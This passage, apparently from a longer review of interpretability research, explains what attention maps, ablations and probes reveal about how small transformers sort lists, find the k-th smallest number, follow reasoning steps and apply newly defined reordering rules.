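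In the first hundred steps or so, the loss fell steeply and a positive diagonal began to form in both heads' OV tables. For a while, both heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers and the loss stayed fairly constant. Then the ranges separated until each head copied its own blocks of neighbouring numbers, which Urdshals and Urdshals call vocabulary-splitting. In McDougall's model, for example, one head handles numbers from roughly 28 to 37 and the other handles most of the rest.

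This division makes a head's attention map harder to interpret. The row for 10 may show a head attending to 12, but if 12 is in the other head's range, that attention has little effect on the output. Averaging a head's map over all lists mixes rows where the head does the sorting with rows where it doesn't.

Urdshals and Urdshals argue that the split is a simpler solution than the overlap. They measured complexity with the local learning coefficient, which estimates how narrow the region of low loss is around the model's current weights. A lower value means that more changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. The coefficient fell as the ranges separated, even without weight decay, a training method that penalises large weights. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, which models in training never quite reach, so its changes are more reliable than its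 values. According to the earlier write-up, there is no conclusive evidence that dividing the range causes the fall.

As the ranges separated, the heads became better adapted to the training lists. The loss fell on lists like these, but not on unfamiliar lists of more closely spaced numbers.

### A head that lowers the number it attends to

Urdshals and Urdshals also trained the two-head model on lists whose sorted numbers were 2.2 apart on average, compared with 4.7 in the ordinary lists. The heads again divided the range of numbers between them, but one head's share kept shrinking. When it could shrink no further, the diagonal of that head's OV table turned negative across the whole range. This is copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small do. The other head then did all the copying, though both heads had similar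 QK tables and so attended to much the same numbers.

Suppose the attention maps of both heads show a weight of 0.9 on the correct next number, but the OV effect for that number is +4 in one head and −4 in the other. The first head raises the number's logit by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the second lowers it by 3.6. With the other logits fixed, the first head multiplies the odds of the correct output by about 37, and the second divides them by the same factor.

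When Urdshals and Urdshals removed the suppressing head by mean ablation, accuracy didn't change, but the loss rose slightly and the model's predictions became less confident. The head therefore seems to make the model slightly more confident, whereas earlier research on GPT-2 suggested that copy suppression helps to limit overconfidence. Urdshals and Urdshals propose that these heads raise or lower confidence to match accuracy, and that a model that is always right benefits from higher confidence.

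The negative diagonal doesn't explain this result, because a head that lowers the correct number's logit more than its competitors' logits should make the model less confident. Other entries in the OV table or layer normalisation may account for the difference, but the ablation can't separate their effects because it removes the head's whole output at once.

### How gaps in the training data select the solution

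The size of the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list strongly influenced what the heads learned. Urdshals and Urdshals varied the gaps by discarding lists with large gaps, by drawing the gaps themselves from a fixed range, and by changing the number of items or the range of numbers. The table gives some of the results, with the most common outcome shown where training runs differed. "One head" means that the other head's weights shrank until it was effectively switched off.

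| Training lists | Mean gap | Variance of gaps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 numbers, sampled evenly | 4.7 | 14.7 | range divided |
| 10 numbers, large gaps discarded | 2.7 | 3.9 | range divided |
| 10 numbers, large gaps discarded | 2.2 | 2.2 | copy suppression |
| 10 numbers, large gaps discarded | 2.0 | 1.6 | one head |
| 10 numbers, gaps from 2 to 21 | 5.2 | 10.8 | range divided |
| 10 numbers, gaps from 2 to 12 | 5.1 | 7.6 | copy suppression |
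| 10 numbers, gaps from 2 to 11 | 5.1 | 6.8 | one head |
| 23 numbers, sampled evenly | 2.2 | 2.3 | one head |

When the mean gap is about 5, the model goes from using one head to copy suppression, and then to dividing the range between heads, as the variance increases. Urdshals and Urdshals think that the model gains too little from a second copying head when the lists are less varied, so weight decay shrinks that head. But the mean and variance don't fully determine the outcome. Two of the datasets have a mean gap of 2.2 and almost the same variance, yet the model learns copy suppression on one and switches a head off on the other. These datasets differ in list length and in the shape of their gap distributions.

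The gaps also affect how finely the heads divide the range. Suppose the scores in a row of the QK table fall by 0.5 for each step up from the current number. If two candidates are 5 apart, their scores differ by 2.5 and the nearer one gets about 12 times as much weight. If they are 2 apart, their scores differ by 1 and the nearer one gets only 2.7 times as much. Lists with small gaps therefore need a steeper fall, and Urdshals and Urdshals propose that a head can achieve this by covering smaller blocks of numbers. In the models that divided the range, the average slope (relative to the overall size of the scores) multiplied by the mean gap stayed almost constant while the mean gap varied about tenfold. This is a correlation across trained models, and Urdshals and Urdshals didn't change the slopes in a finished model to see whether it then sorted lists with different gaps better.

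The model trained on ordinary lists handled large gaps poorly. Fewer than 1 per cent of its predictions used the parts of its QK tables that handle these gaps. Mean loss in those parts ranged from 0.30 to 0.62, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 elsewhere. In one of them, the scores rose with distance, which favours the wrong number.

### Two algorithms with the same accuracy

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, gave a model an attention layer it didn't need. Their main models have two standard layers with one head each. The models sort lists of distinct numbers from 1 to a maximum that varies between experiments, and the training lists usually contain 16 numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues left out position encodings to avoid positions the models hadn't been trained on, and trained on new lists at every step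 until the loss was close to zero.

All these models sorted lists of 16 numbers correctly. With the second attention layer removed, some still sorted perfectly, while others got almost every list wrong. Gatmiry and colleagues call the first group's method a single-stage solution and the second group's a two-stage solution. Every model needed the first attention layer. The ablation removes only the attention part of the second layer, so a single-stage model can still use both MLPs.

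The random starting weights determined which solution a model learned. With the same initial scale of 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 models became two-stage. All of them did when the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with the larger starting weights develops useful structure earlier, so the first layer can solve the task before the second becomes involved. Harder tasks also produced more two-stage models. Nearly all models were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, and most were two-stage when they went up to 512.

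On longer lists, the two solutions gave very different results, but only when each layer had a single head.

| Model, trained on 16 numbers | Accuracy at 16 | Accuracy on much longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, one head each, two-stage | 100% | almost perfect |
| Two layers, one head each, single-stage | 100% | falls substantially |
| Two layers, two heads each, single-stage | near-perfect | stays high |
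| One layer, one head | near-perfect | falls substantially |
| One layer, two heads | near-perfect | stays high |

In an experiment with numbers up to 256, every two-stage model trained on lists of 16 or more numbers generalised essentially perfectly to lists of 256, which contain every available number. Results varied for models trained on shorter lists, and none of them was perfect on lists of 256. The two-head results show that a second head in the same layer can also prevent the failure on longer lists, so a model doesn't need the two-stage solution to handle them. Gatmiry and colleagues don't explain how the sorting is split between the two heads.

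### Why longer lists are harder

Longer lists from a fixed range have smaller gaps. If K different numbers are drawn at random from the range 1 to N, the mean gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1) and the expected share of gaps equal to 1 is K/N. The table gives these values for N = 256, along with the chance that two neighbouring gaps are both 1, which means three consecutive numbers.

| List length | Mean gap | Gaps equal to 1 | Neighbouring gaps both 1 |
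|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 7.8 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 6% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 25% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

On average, a list of 16 numbers contains about one pair that differs by 1, so isolated small gaps are common in training. Dense clusters are rare in lists of that length but common in long lists.

Gatmiry and colleagues tested clusters directly with shuffled runs of consecutive numbers. Single-stage models couldn't sort even short runs, while two-stage models trained on 12 or more numbers made no errors. Training on longer lists made the single-stage models more robust. Those trained on lists of 32 numbers got 89 per cent of the predictions right on a run of 32, and those trained on lists of 64 got a run of 64 entirely right. But longer training lists contain few large gaps, so the largest gap a model could handle shrank as the training length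 grew. Two-stage models usually handled larger gaps than single-stage models.

The attention maps suggest why single-stage models fail. The first head usually puts its largest weight on the next number in sorted order, but it also puts some weight on nearby larger numbers. At the training length, an average of about 3.6 items had weights above 0.04. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesise that the head picks out these candidates and the MLPs choose among them, since the output is often right even when the largest weight is on the wrong number. In longer lists, the weight spreads over more items, which is a form of attention dispersion. At eight times the training length, the number of items above the threshold rose to 8.7, compared with 3.1 for the first layer of a two-stage model.

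### How the two layers share the work

In two-stage models, the first layer mainly handles small gaps and the second handles large ones. The attention maps first suggested this. As the gap to the next number grows, the first head attends less to the unsorted list and more to the separator and to numbers the model has already produced, none of which can be the answer. This pattern alone doesn't show that the first layer stops contributing, because attention to the separator could still be useful.

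Two kinds of intervention give stronger evidence that the layers divide the work. The first was to remove the second attention layer and measure accuracy separately for each gap. Most two-stage models still predicted the next number perfectly when the gap was 1, although they could hardly sort a complete random list. A minority failed even at a gap of 1, so not all two-stage models divide the work in the same way. The size of the current number can also matter. In one analysis, the first layer alone was close to chance at a gap of 1 for small numbers but nearly perfect for numbers above about 250. At a gap of 50, it failed for numbers of all sizes.

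Gatmiry and colleagues also forced a head to attend to a chosen number and recorded how often the model then produced that number. For the first head, they changed only the signal that bypasses the second attention layer, so the second head still received its normal input. They averaged the results over 23 two-stage models with lists of 32 numbers up to 512. At a gap of 1, redirecting either head could change the output, though the effect varied widely between models. In about 20 per cent of cases, either redirection worked on its own for the same input. By a gap of 20, redirecting the first head had almost no effect, while redirecting the second still worked nearly every time.

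This experiment shows that the second head controls the output at larger gaps. The first layer may still matter there, because it can influence where the second head attends.

### A hint from the first layer to the second

At average gaps, the second head gave its largest weight to the correct next number about 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 86 per cent for the first head. Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the first layer helps by supplying an approximate upper limit for the answer. Suppose the current number is 250 and the first head attends to 280, when the correct next number is 262. Information about 280 passes through the first MLP and changes the second head's query. The second head then gives high scores to numbers between 250 and 280, so it can find 262 without ranking every number in the list.

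They tested this by forcing the first head to attend to different numbers while the current number stayed at 250. The second head usually favoured a number between 250 and the forced target. This number rose with the target but levelled off at about 300. When the first head's attention was spread over several numbers, the second head mostly followed the smallest of them, which makes sense if the correct answer is near the lower end of the candidates.

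In 13 of the 15 two-stage models that Gatmiry and colleagues examined, feeding the second attention layer only the first MLP's output barely reduced accuracy. The other two used additional information. In the typical models, the second head's scores depended on what the first layer had gathered at the current number's position and hardly at all on what it had gathered at the candidates' positions.

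These interventions are good evidence that the first layer can direct the second layer's search. They bear less directly on length generalisation, because the pattern no longer holds when the forced target is very close to the current number, as it usually is in the longest lists. Gatmiry and colleagues therefore expect the hint to matter mainly at intermediate lengths. For the longest lists, their explanation depends more on how the first layer handles small gaps.

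Correlations across models fit that explanation. Among two-stage models trained on lists of four numbers, the more first-layer weight a model gave to the unsorted list when the gap was 1, the more accurate it tended to be on lists of 256 (correlation 0.77). Models whose second head had fewer candidates at the training length also did better on long lists.

### Predicting the better algorithm from short lists

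Both solutions scored 100 per cent on lists of 16, so accuracy at that length couldn't have shown which models would generalise. Ablating the second layer at that length separates the models into two groups, but it doesn't show which group will generalise better. Choosing the single-stage models because their solution was simpler would have been a mistake, since the two-stage models generalised better.

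The same researcher would have been right about the related task of finding the smallest number in a list, where Gatmiry and colleagues found that single-stage models generalised better than two-stage models. The two-stage models failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. For the two-head sorting models, a prediction based on the ablation result would have been wrong again. Researchers can therefore use the ablation result to predict generalisation only if they already know how it relates to performance for that task and architecture.

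A more specific clue was that, in attention maps at the training length, the first head had 3.6 candidates on average in single-stage models and about 1.5 in two-stage models. This might have suggested that single-stage models would struggle with denser lists. But the wider spread could easily have seemed harmless, because these models also produced correct answers when the largest weight was on the wrong number.

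Evidence from another task suggests that such clues can be predictive. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In training, a model could succeed either by counting opening and closing brackets or by checking that they were properly nested. On new strings where these rules gave different answers, different models followed different rules. On strings like those used in training, some attention heads gave distinctly different weights to the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Models with these heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings.

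The presence of these heads predicted the nesting rule, but ablation showed that some of them worked against it. Removing a head had effects on familiar strings that were only weakly correlated with its effects on new ones. An attention pattern can therefore help predict a model's behaviour without causing it. The prediction depends on a regularity across many trained models, which a researcher with a single model would have to assume.

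A better test for sorting is a shuffled run of 16 consecutive numbers, which is no longer than the training lists but has gaps as small as those in the longest possible list. Two-stage models can sort it, but single-stage models fail. A researcher could have chosen this test by calculating the gaps, without looking at an attention map.

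## Recovering the steps of finding the k-th smallest number

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, studied whether a language model's layers carry out separate steps in a recognisable order when it finds the k-th smallest number in a list. A model that names only the fourth-smallest number, for example, produces a single token, so it has to make all the necessary comparisons in one pass through its layers, whereas a model that sorts the whole list can spread the work over its outputs, finding one number at a time.

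The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to find the k-th smallest number in a list. Each input was a list of 16 numbers in random order, with each number encoded as one token. They trained a separate model for each k from 1 to 8, using about 980,000 lists. On new lists, accuracy fell from 99.6 per cent at k = 1 to 91.3 per cent at k = 8.

Hou and colleagues proposed that the models first pick out the k smallest numbers and then choose the largest of them. If k = 3 and the four smallest numbers in the list are 4, 9, 15 and 22, the first step finds 4, 9 and 15, and the second chooses 15. They describe this as a reasoning tree, with the k smallest numbers as leaves and the answer as the root.

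### Averaging attention by rank

GPT-2 has a causal mask, so only the last position, which also predicts the answer, can attend to the whole list. Hou and colleagues took this position's attention weights in each layer, reordered them from the smallest number to the largest, and averaged them over the test lists. The resulting map has a row for each rank and a column for each layer, so it shows how attention changes through the network.

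As with the coloured shapes, averaging in input order would blur the pattern. Suppose k = 3 and a layer gives a weight of 0.3 to each of the three smallest numbers and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other 13. In a random list, the three smallest numbers are equally likely to be anywhere, so the average weight at every input position is 1/16, or about 0.06. Averaging by rank keeps the first three weights at 0.3 and the others below 0.01. Hou and colleagues also plotted an average in input order and found that the weights were spread evenly.

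In the averages by rank, the lower layers attended mainly to the k smallest numbers and the upper layers to the answer. Other positions behaved similarly. In a separate test with k = 2, Hou and colleagues put the two relevant numbers at positions 8 and 12 in every list, which let them average without rearranging. Most positions attended to both numbers in the lower layers and to the answer in the upper ones.

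### MechanisticProbe step by step

Hou and colleagues measured this pattern with MechanisticProbe. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so a list of 16 tokens produces 144 × 16² = 36,864 attention weights, including the masked ones. Keeping only the last token's weights leaves 2,304. Averaging these across the 12 heads in each layer leaves 192, one per layer for each number in the list.

Two classifiers use these weights. The first predicts whether a number is among the k smallest. The second is applied only to the k smallest and predicts each one's height in the tree, which in this task amounts to predicting whether it is the answer. Both are nearest-neighbour classifiers, which assign the most common label among the most similar labelled examples. Hou and colleagues wanted a simple classifier so that a high score would reflect information in the attention weights rather than the classifier's ability to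 learn the task.

They scored both classifiers with macro F1. F1 combines the share of selected items that are correct with the share of correct items that the classifier selects, and the macro version counts rare labels as much as common ones. When k = 1, a classifier that rejected every number would be right 93.75 per cent of the time, but its macro F1 would be 48.4 per cent. Attention weights from a GPT-2 with random parameters gave almost exactly the same macro F1.

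The final score measures how far the result exceeds this random baseline:

S = (F1 − F1_random) / (1 − F1_random)

At k = 2, the fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.968 for finding the two smallest numbers, compared with 0.486 for the random model. The score is therefore (0.968 − 0.486)/(1 − 0.486), or about 0.94. A score of 0 means that the attention weights are no more informative than those of a random model, and a score of 1 means perfect classification.

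MechanisticProbe keeps each layer's attention map separate, whereas attention rollout multiplies the maps together. Hou and colleagues give a mathematical reason for keeping them separate. In a model with a causal mask, every position can attend to the first token. If that token always gets a weight of at least ε, its accumulated share after L layers is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^L. With ε = 0.05 and 32 layers, this lower bound is 0.81, so the first token would dominate the result whatever the task. The calculation ignores the residual stream, which preserves each position's own vector.

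### Scores before and after fine-tuning

The table gives some of the scores, multiplied by 100. GPT-2's accuracy before fine-tuning was zero for every k. At k = 1 there is only one relevant number, so the second classifier has nothing to distinguish.

| k | Accuracy after (%) | Finding the k smallest, before | Finding the k smallest, after | Picking the answer, before | Picking the answer, after |
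|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6 | 7.1 | 92.9 | – | – |
| 2 | 99.4 | 5.9 | 93.7 | 20.7 | 98.1 |
| 4 | 94.9 | 20.7 | 88.3 | 8.0 | 92.5 |
| 6 | 92.6 | 24.8 | 86.9 | 11.2 | 95.1 |
| 8 | 91.3 | 22.3 | 78.7 | 1.1 | 93.9 |

The large increase shows that fine-tuning made attention depend strongly on rank. Before fine-tuning, a model that never gave the right answer could still score about 25 for finding the k smallest numbers, probably because its attention already varied slightly with the size of the numbers. Scores this low are therefore weak evidence that a model is carrying out the step.

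Hou and colleagues also fine-tuned only some of the parameters, with k = 2. Training only the attention parameters gave 99.3 per cent accuracy, and training only the MLPs gave 94.1 per cent. Both produced attention patterns much like those of the fully fine-tuned model. Training only the MLPs can change the attention patterns, even though the query and key matrices stay the same, because the MLPs change the residual stream that later heads take as input.

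To find when the information appears, Hou and colleagues gave the classifiers only the weights from the first layer up to a chosen layer. The score for finding the k smallest numbers was high after the first few layers and then rose gradually. The score for picking the answer became high only at layer 10. Both scores are cumulative, so they show when attention first separates the numbers, not when each layer finishes using them.

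### Removing heads that focus on rank or position

Hou and colleagues removed heads to test whether the model uses the information that the classifiers found. They first averaged each head's attention by rank and calculated the entropy of the result:

H = −Σ pᵣ log₂ pᵣ

where pᵣ is the average weight on rank r. A head that always attends to the smallest number has an entropy of 0, and one that attends equally to all 16 ranks has an entropy of 4 bits. They calculated a second entropy from the head's average attention to each input position. Rank and position are independent in random lists, so a head that always attends to one rank spreads its attention evenly over positions, and a head can't be strongly focused on both. Most heads were focused on one or the other.

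Hou and colleagues then removed heads, starting with the most focused. Removing the 10 per cent with the lowest rank entropy, about 14 of the 144 heads, sharply reduced accuracy. Removing the 40 per cent with the lowest position entropy, about 58 heads, made little difference. At k = 1, accuracy remained high even after they removed the 90 per cent of heads with the lowest position entropy, so a small group of heads with little preference for position was nearly enough for the task.

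They conclude that GPT-2 follows the proposed reasoning tree. The removal test supports only the narrower conclusion that the model relies on heads whose attention depends on rank. Any method of finding the k-th smallest number has to use the sizes of the numbers, so the test doesn't distinguish the two proposed steps from other methods. It also treats rank-focused heads in all layers as one group. It would be more informative to remove only the heads in the lower layers and check whether the upper layers still attend to the answer. Redirecting the lower heads' attention, as Gatmiry and colleagues did in their sorting models, would be better still.

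The late attention to the answer is also weak evidence of how the model found it. The model has to get the answer to the last position before outputting it, and a head can do this by attending to the answer and copying it. An upper layer would then show the same pattern whichever method the model had used.

A simpler process could also explain the early attention to small numbers. Each model was trained for one k on lists of one length, so the answer is usually near a typical value. For example, if the lists contained 16 different numbers from 1 to 500, the fourth-smallest would average about 118, with a standard deviation of about 49. A lower layer could attend more to numbers below about 150 without comparing them with the rest of the list, and its average attention map would look much like that of a layer that selects the four smallest. Testing the models on lists drawn only from 300 to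 500 would help separate these explanations, because a fixed bias towards low values would no longer pick out the right numbers.

Hou and colleagues found further support for their account by fine-tuning new models on harder lists, with 64 numbers and k from 1 to 32. Accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 15 per cent as k increased. The score for finding the k smallest numbers stayed above 30, but the score for picking the answer from them dropped to zero at around k = 20. They suggest that the model performs the steps in sequence and that the second fails first. This is plausible, but the second score would probably fall whenever the model attended to the wrong final number, whatever the cause. The experiment also provides little evidence about length generalisation, because the new models were trained on the longer lists.

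### Facts, rules and science questions in LLaMA

Hou and colleagues also applied MechanisticProbe to LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer language model that Meta released in 2023 and that is now several generations old. They tested it on two sets of language problems. In ProofWriter, the model reads facts and rules and decides whether a further statement is true. The second set was a subset of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a collection of school science questions, about 1,000 of which are annotated with the reasoning needed to answer them.

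These inputs are longer than a list of numbers, so the method needed more simplification. Hou and colleagues combined the attention weights for all the tokens in a statement and removed attention from layers where the model didn't need it. They also limited the ProofWriter analysis to trees of depth at most 1, which make up about 70 per cent of the dataset. In deeper trees, the correct order of steps can be ambiguous. Given A and the rules "if A then B" and "if B then C", a model can reach C by first deriving B or by first combining the rules into "if A then C".

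The table shows results for ProofWriter problems that require one fact and one rule, with the other statements irrelevant. The four-shot model received four solved examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned model answered every problem correctly.

| Statements | Four-shot accuracy (%) | Finding useful statements, four-shot | Finding useful statements, fine-tuned | Ordering them, four-shot | Ordering them, fine-tuned |
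|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.1 | 44.8 | 48.1 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.4 | 40.1 | 83.8 | 96.4 |
| 16 | 89.6 | 17.2 | 21.1 | 77.9 | 89.3 |
| 24 | 86.1 | 9.4 | 17.3 | 80.3 | 94.4 |

As the number of statements rises from 4 to 24, the four-shot model's score for identifying the useful ones falls from 44.8 to 9.4, while its accuracy falls only from 95.1 to 86.1 per cent. The contrast is sharper in the fine-tuned model, which scores 17.3 at 24 statements with 100 per cent accuracy. Unless it relies on a shortcut, the fine-tuned model must be using the relevant fact and rule, but the simplified attention weights hardly distinguish them from the other statements.

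The mismatch is reversed on ARC, where the scores for finding useful statements were about 97 but the model answered only just over half of the questions correctly. Attending to the right statements evidently wasn't enough. The two datasets differ in many ways, and irrelevant statements may be easier to recognise in ARC, but the comparison shows that these scores are only loosely related to performance.

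Across 2,048 random groups of ProofWriter problems, Hou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between the score for ordering the useful statements and four-shot accuracy, compared with 0.27 for the first score. Groups with a high ordering score were also less affected when the researchers negated an irrelevant statement. These are correlations, and the difficulty of the problems could affect both the score and the model's performance. The head-removal test covered only GPT-2, so there is no equivalent causal evidence for LLaMA.

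LLaMA's score for finding useful statements levelled off at layer 2, and its ordering score rose until the middle layers. This resembles the GPT-2 result, but a score that levels off at a value of 9 or 17 is weak evidence that the model has finished selecting the statements by layer 2.

### What averaging over heads can hide

Averaging over heads may explain some of the low scores. Suppose a layer has 32 heads and the problem has 24 statements. One head gives 0.9 of its attention to the useful statement, and the other 31 heads attend equally to all 24. In that head, the useful statement gets about 200 times as much weight as any other. After averaging, it gets 0.07 and the others get 0.04, so modest variation among the other heads could hide the difference.

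A nearest-neighbour classifier can also miss information because it compares cases by their overall similarity. Larger, irrelevant differences in other layers can hide a small but consistent difference in one layer. A trained linear classifier could give that layer more influence, but it could also more easily learn the task itself. A low score therefore means that the nearest-neighbour classifier couldn't find the information in these averages, and the full set of attention weights may still contain it.

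Hou and colleagues acknowledge that heads can have different functions. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how language models combine evidence from sequences of letters, uses only heads that attend to the letters for one of its attention measures. Averaging over all heads would mix in attention that serves other purposes.

*Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) shows clear differences between heads in the last layer of Qwen3-8B, a newer language model, as it wrote out a solution to a ProofWriter problem. In one head, each token mostly attended to itself. In another, many later tokens attended to a newly derived conclusion, forming vertical lines in the attention map. A third had short diagonals where the model copied a conclusion into its list of known facts. Averaging the heads would blend these three patterns.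 Nguyen and colleagues also changed the attention scores of selected heads to strengthen the link between each rule's label and its text, and report that this improved reasoning on several benchmarks.

Averaging attention over heads can still help locate the layers that matter. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied a model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. When they attached the names to the wrong descriptions, the model often followed the name. Blocking attention to the names in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced this error from 67 to 16 per cent in one version of the model. Averaged attention was a fairly good guide to which layers mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but for individual heads the correlation between attention and the effect of removing the head was only 0.01. These results come from one architecture and synthetic questions,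 but they suggest that Hou and colleagues' layer-by-layer results may be more reliable than conclusions about particular heads.

### Looking for reasoning steps in newer models

Researchers disagree about how much MechanisticProbe established. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) cites it as evidence that language models perform multi-step reasoning internally. Zhang, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits*, accept that the models contain reasoning trees but say it is unclear which reasoning mechanism the models use. Their view fits the GPT-2 evidence better, because several methods could produce the same map.

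Most studies of newer models address the same question but use different measurements. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He et al., 2026) also used ProofWriter, but with proofs up to depth 5, and examined hidden states instead of attention weights. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B a problem and one statement from its proof, then trained linear probes to predict where the statement belongs in the proof. The probes worked best around layer 25, and deeper steps were easiest to predict in later layers. These probes did much better than probes given only the statement or its words, so the wording alone is less likely to explain the result.

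This is broadly similar to the layered pattern in LLaMA. But the model received each intermediate conclusion as part of the input, so the main experiment shows that it can place a given statement in the proof, not that it would have derived it. Zhong and colleagues also tested causation by adjusting Qwen3-4B's hidden states towards the correct proof structure while it generated an answer, which turned some wrong answers into right ones. *H-Probes* (2026) likewise finds information about depth and distance in models that trace paths through small trees, but cautions that its interventions don't rule out every alternative explanation.

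*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., 2026) challenges this kind of inference. It examines Coconut, a model that replaces written reasoning steps with hidden vectors, each fed back in to produce the next. Earlier researchers had found a pattern in these vectors that looked like a breadth-first search through a graph, but Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model without the feedback. Removing the hidden steps barely changed Coconut's accuracy on the graph task, where the pattern appeared (98.0 to 97.8 per cent), but cut its accuracy on arithmetic problems from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent.

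The strongest evidence for separate steps in newer models comes from experiments on individual heads. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, compared pairs of prompts that differed in one fact, rule or example of the search order. They copied a head's output from one run into the other and measured how much this restored the original choice. In four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the heads that read facts and rules were generally in earlier layers than those that selected the next step. On synthetic problems, zeroing the outputs of about 3 per cent of the heads reduced the accuracy of individual reasoning steps to almost nothing, while removing the same share at random lowered it much less.

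The same heads mattered on ProofWriter, although the researchers had selected them using synthetic problems, which is some evidence that they have a general role in deduction. Removing them also reduced performance on a general knowledge test more than removing random heads did, so they aren't used only for logic. These models wrote out their intermediate conclusions, so the experiment shows how the models choose each written step, whereas GPT-2 had to find the k-th smallest number without writing anything down.

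Models may also attend to a passage of written reasoning for its position rather than its content, a new version of the problem that Hou and colleagues addressed with their two entropies. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares attention to a model's real reasoning with attention to the same sentences in random order. The two differed by 0 to 6 percentage points in a small Qwen3 model, which the study interprets as purely positional attention, and by 7 to 19 points in DeepSeek-R1. *Thought Anchors* (2025) tests whether later steps depend on earlier ones. It identifies sentences that receive unusually high attention from later ones, then suppresses attention to a chosen sentence and measures how the predictions for each later sentence change.

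## Applying a newly defined reordering rule to new items

Tang and colleagues studied a small transformer whose prompts each define reordering rules by example. The model has to apply one of these rules to different items. It can't rely on a rule stored in its weights, unlike a model trained only to sort, whose rule never changes. The researchers traced how the model does this through six attention heads, then edited the information passing between the heads to see whether the output changed as their account predicted.

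### Learning a rule from one example

Each prompt starts with a question, such as A S B. The rest of the prompt gives the colours of some symbols (A = red, B = blue, D = pink) and an example of the function S:

B S D = pink blue pink

The model must infer from this example that S outputs the colour of its right argument, then its left, then its right again. The correct output for A S B is therefore blue, red, blue.

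The task uses six colours and nine symbols. Each prompt assigns colours to three or four symbols and defines two to four functions, some of which take a single argument. Each output has two to five colours. Tang and colleagues assigned the symbols' roles at random, so the model can't learn a fixed meaning for any symbol. For example, S might be a function in one prompt and stand for red in the next.

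The model is an encoder-decoder with two layers on each side and eight heads in each attention module. After 50 passes through 10,000 training prompts, it reached 94 per cent accuracy on 2,000 held-out prompts. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) reported 98 per cent for a model of the same design in an earlier version of the study, *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*. The important heads have the same index numbers in both versions, so this may be the same trained model tested on different prompts.

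The test prompts were new combinations, but the model had probably seen all the rules in training, so the test doesn't measure how well it handles unfamiliar ones. With two arguments and outputs of two to five colours, only 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 60 patterns are possible, and the training prompts contain at least 20,000 function definitions. In principle, the model could have learned 60 separate procedures and used the example to choose between them, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that it has a general method.

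### Turning colours into positions and back

Tang and colleagues describe a general three-step method, which they call unbind, rebind and produce. The model first converts the output of the example into positions. In B S D, B (blue) is at position 1, S at 2 and D (pink) at 3, so "pink blue pink" becomes 3, 1, 3. The new arguments then replace the old ones at these positions. In A S B, A (red) is at position 1 and B (blue) is at position 3. Finally, the model outputs the colour at each position in the list 3, 1, 3, which gives "blue red blue".

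The table shows the six main heads at work on the first output colour. A "primitive" is a symbol that stands for a colour.

| Head | Layer | What attends to what | What the head passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-broadcast | encoder, first | B in the colour list → B in the question | B is at position 3 in the question |
| Primitive-pairing | encoder, second | blue → B | blue has position 3 in the question |
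| Primitive-retrieval | encoder, second | first pink in the example → D | where D is in the prompt |
| Function-retrieval | encoder, second | first pink in the example → S | where S is in the prompt |
| Right-hand-side scanner | decoder, first | start token → first pink in the example | the first output comes from position 3 |
| Output | decoder, second | start token → blue | the colour blue |

The attention maps supply only the third column of the table. Tang and colleagues had to trace the contents of the vectors to fill in the last column.

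The output head's key for blue includes position 3, because B is third in the question. Its query at the start token also includes position 3, because the first colour in the example came from the third symbol. This match gives blue a high score, and the OV circuit copies blue to the output. Blue then becomes the decoder's next input. The scanner head moves on to the second colour in the example, and the output head attends to red, the colour with position 1.

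The word "blue" in the example's output is associated with two positions because it stands for B, which is at position 1 in the example and position 3 in the question. The scanner head picks up the 1, while the output head's keys contain the 3. An attention map has a single column for this token, so it can't show which position a head is using.

The model also has to calculate D's position within its own definition, because its position vectors count from the start of the prompt. If the prompt contains only the statements above, with a mark between each pair, S is the 18th token and D is the 19th. Tang and colleagues propose that the model compares these two positions. D comes one place after S, so it is at position 3 in the definition, while B comes one place before S, so it is at position 1. This would explain why pink attends to both D and S.

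The three steps describe the logic of the method, not the order of the layers. The second encoder layer contains both the heads that convert the example into positions and the head that passes the new positions to the colours. Some of the computation must also happen earlier than the table suggests. For pink to attend to D, the model has to have information that D stands for pink in this prompt. The weights can't store this pairing because it changes from prompt to prompt. The first encoder layer must therefore gather it, and the map of the second layer shows only the result.

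### Tracing the queries and keys

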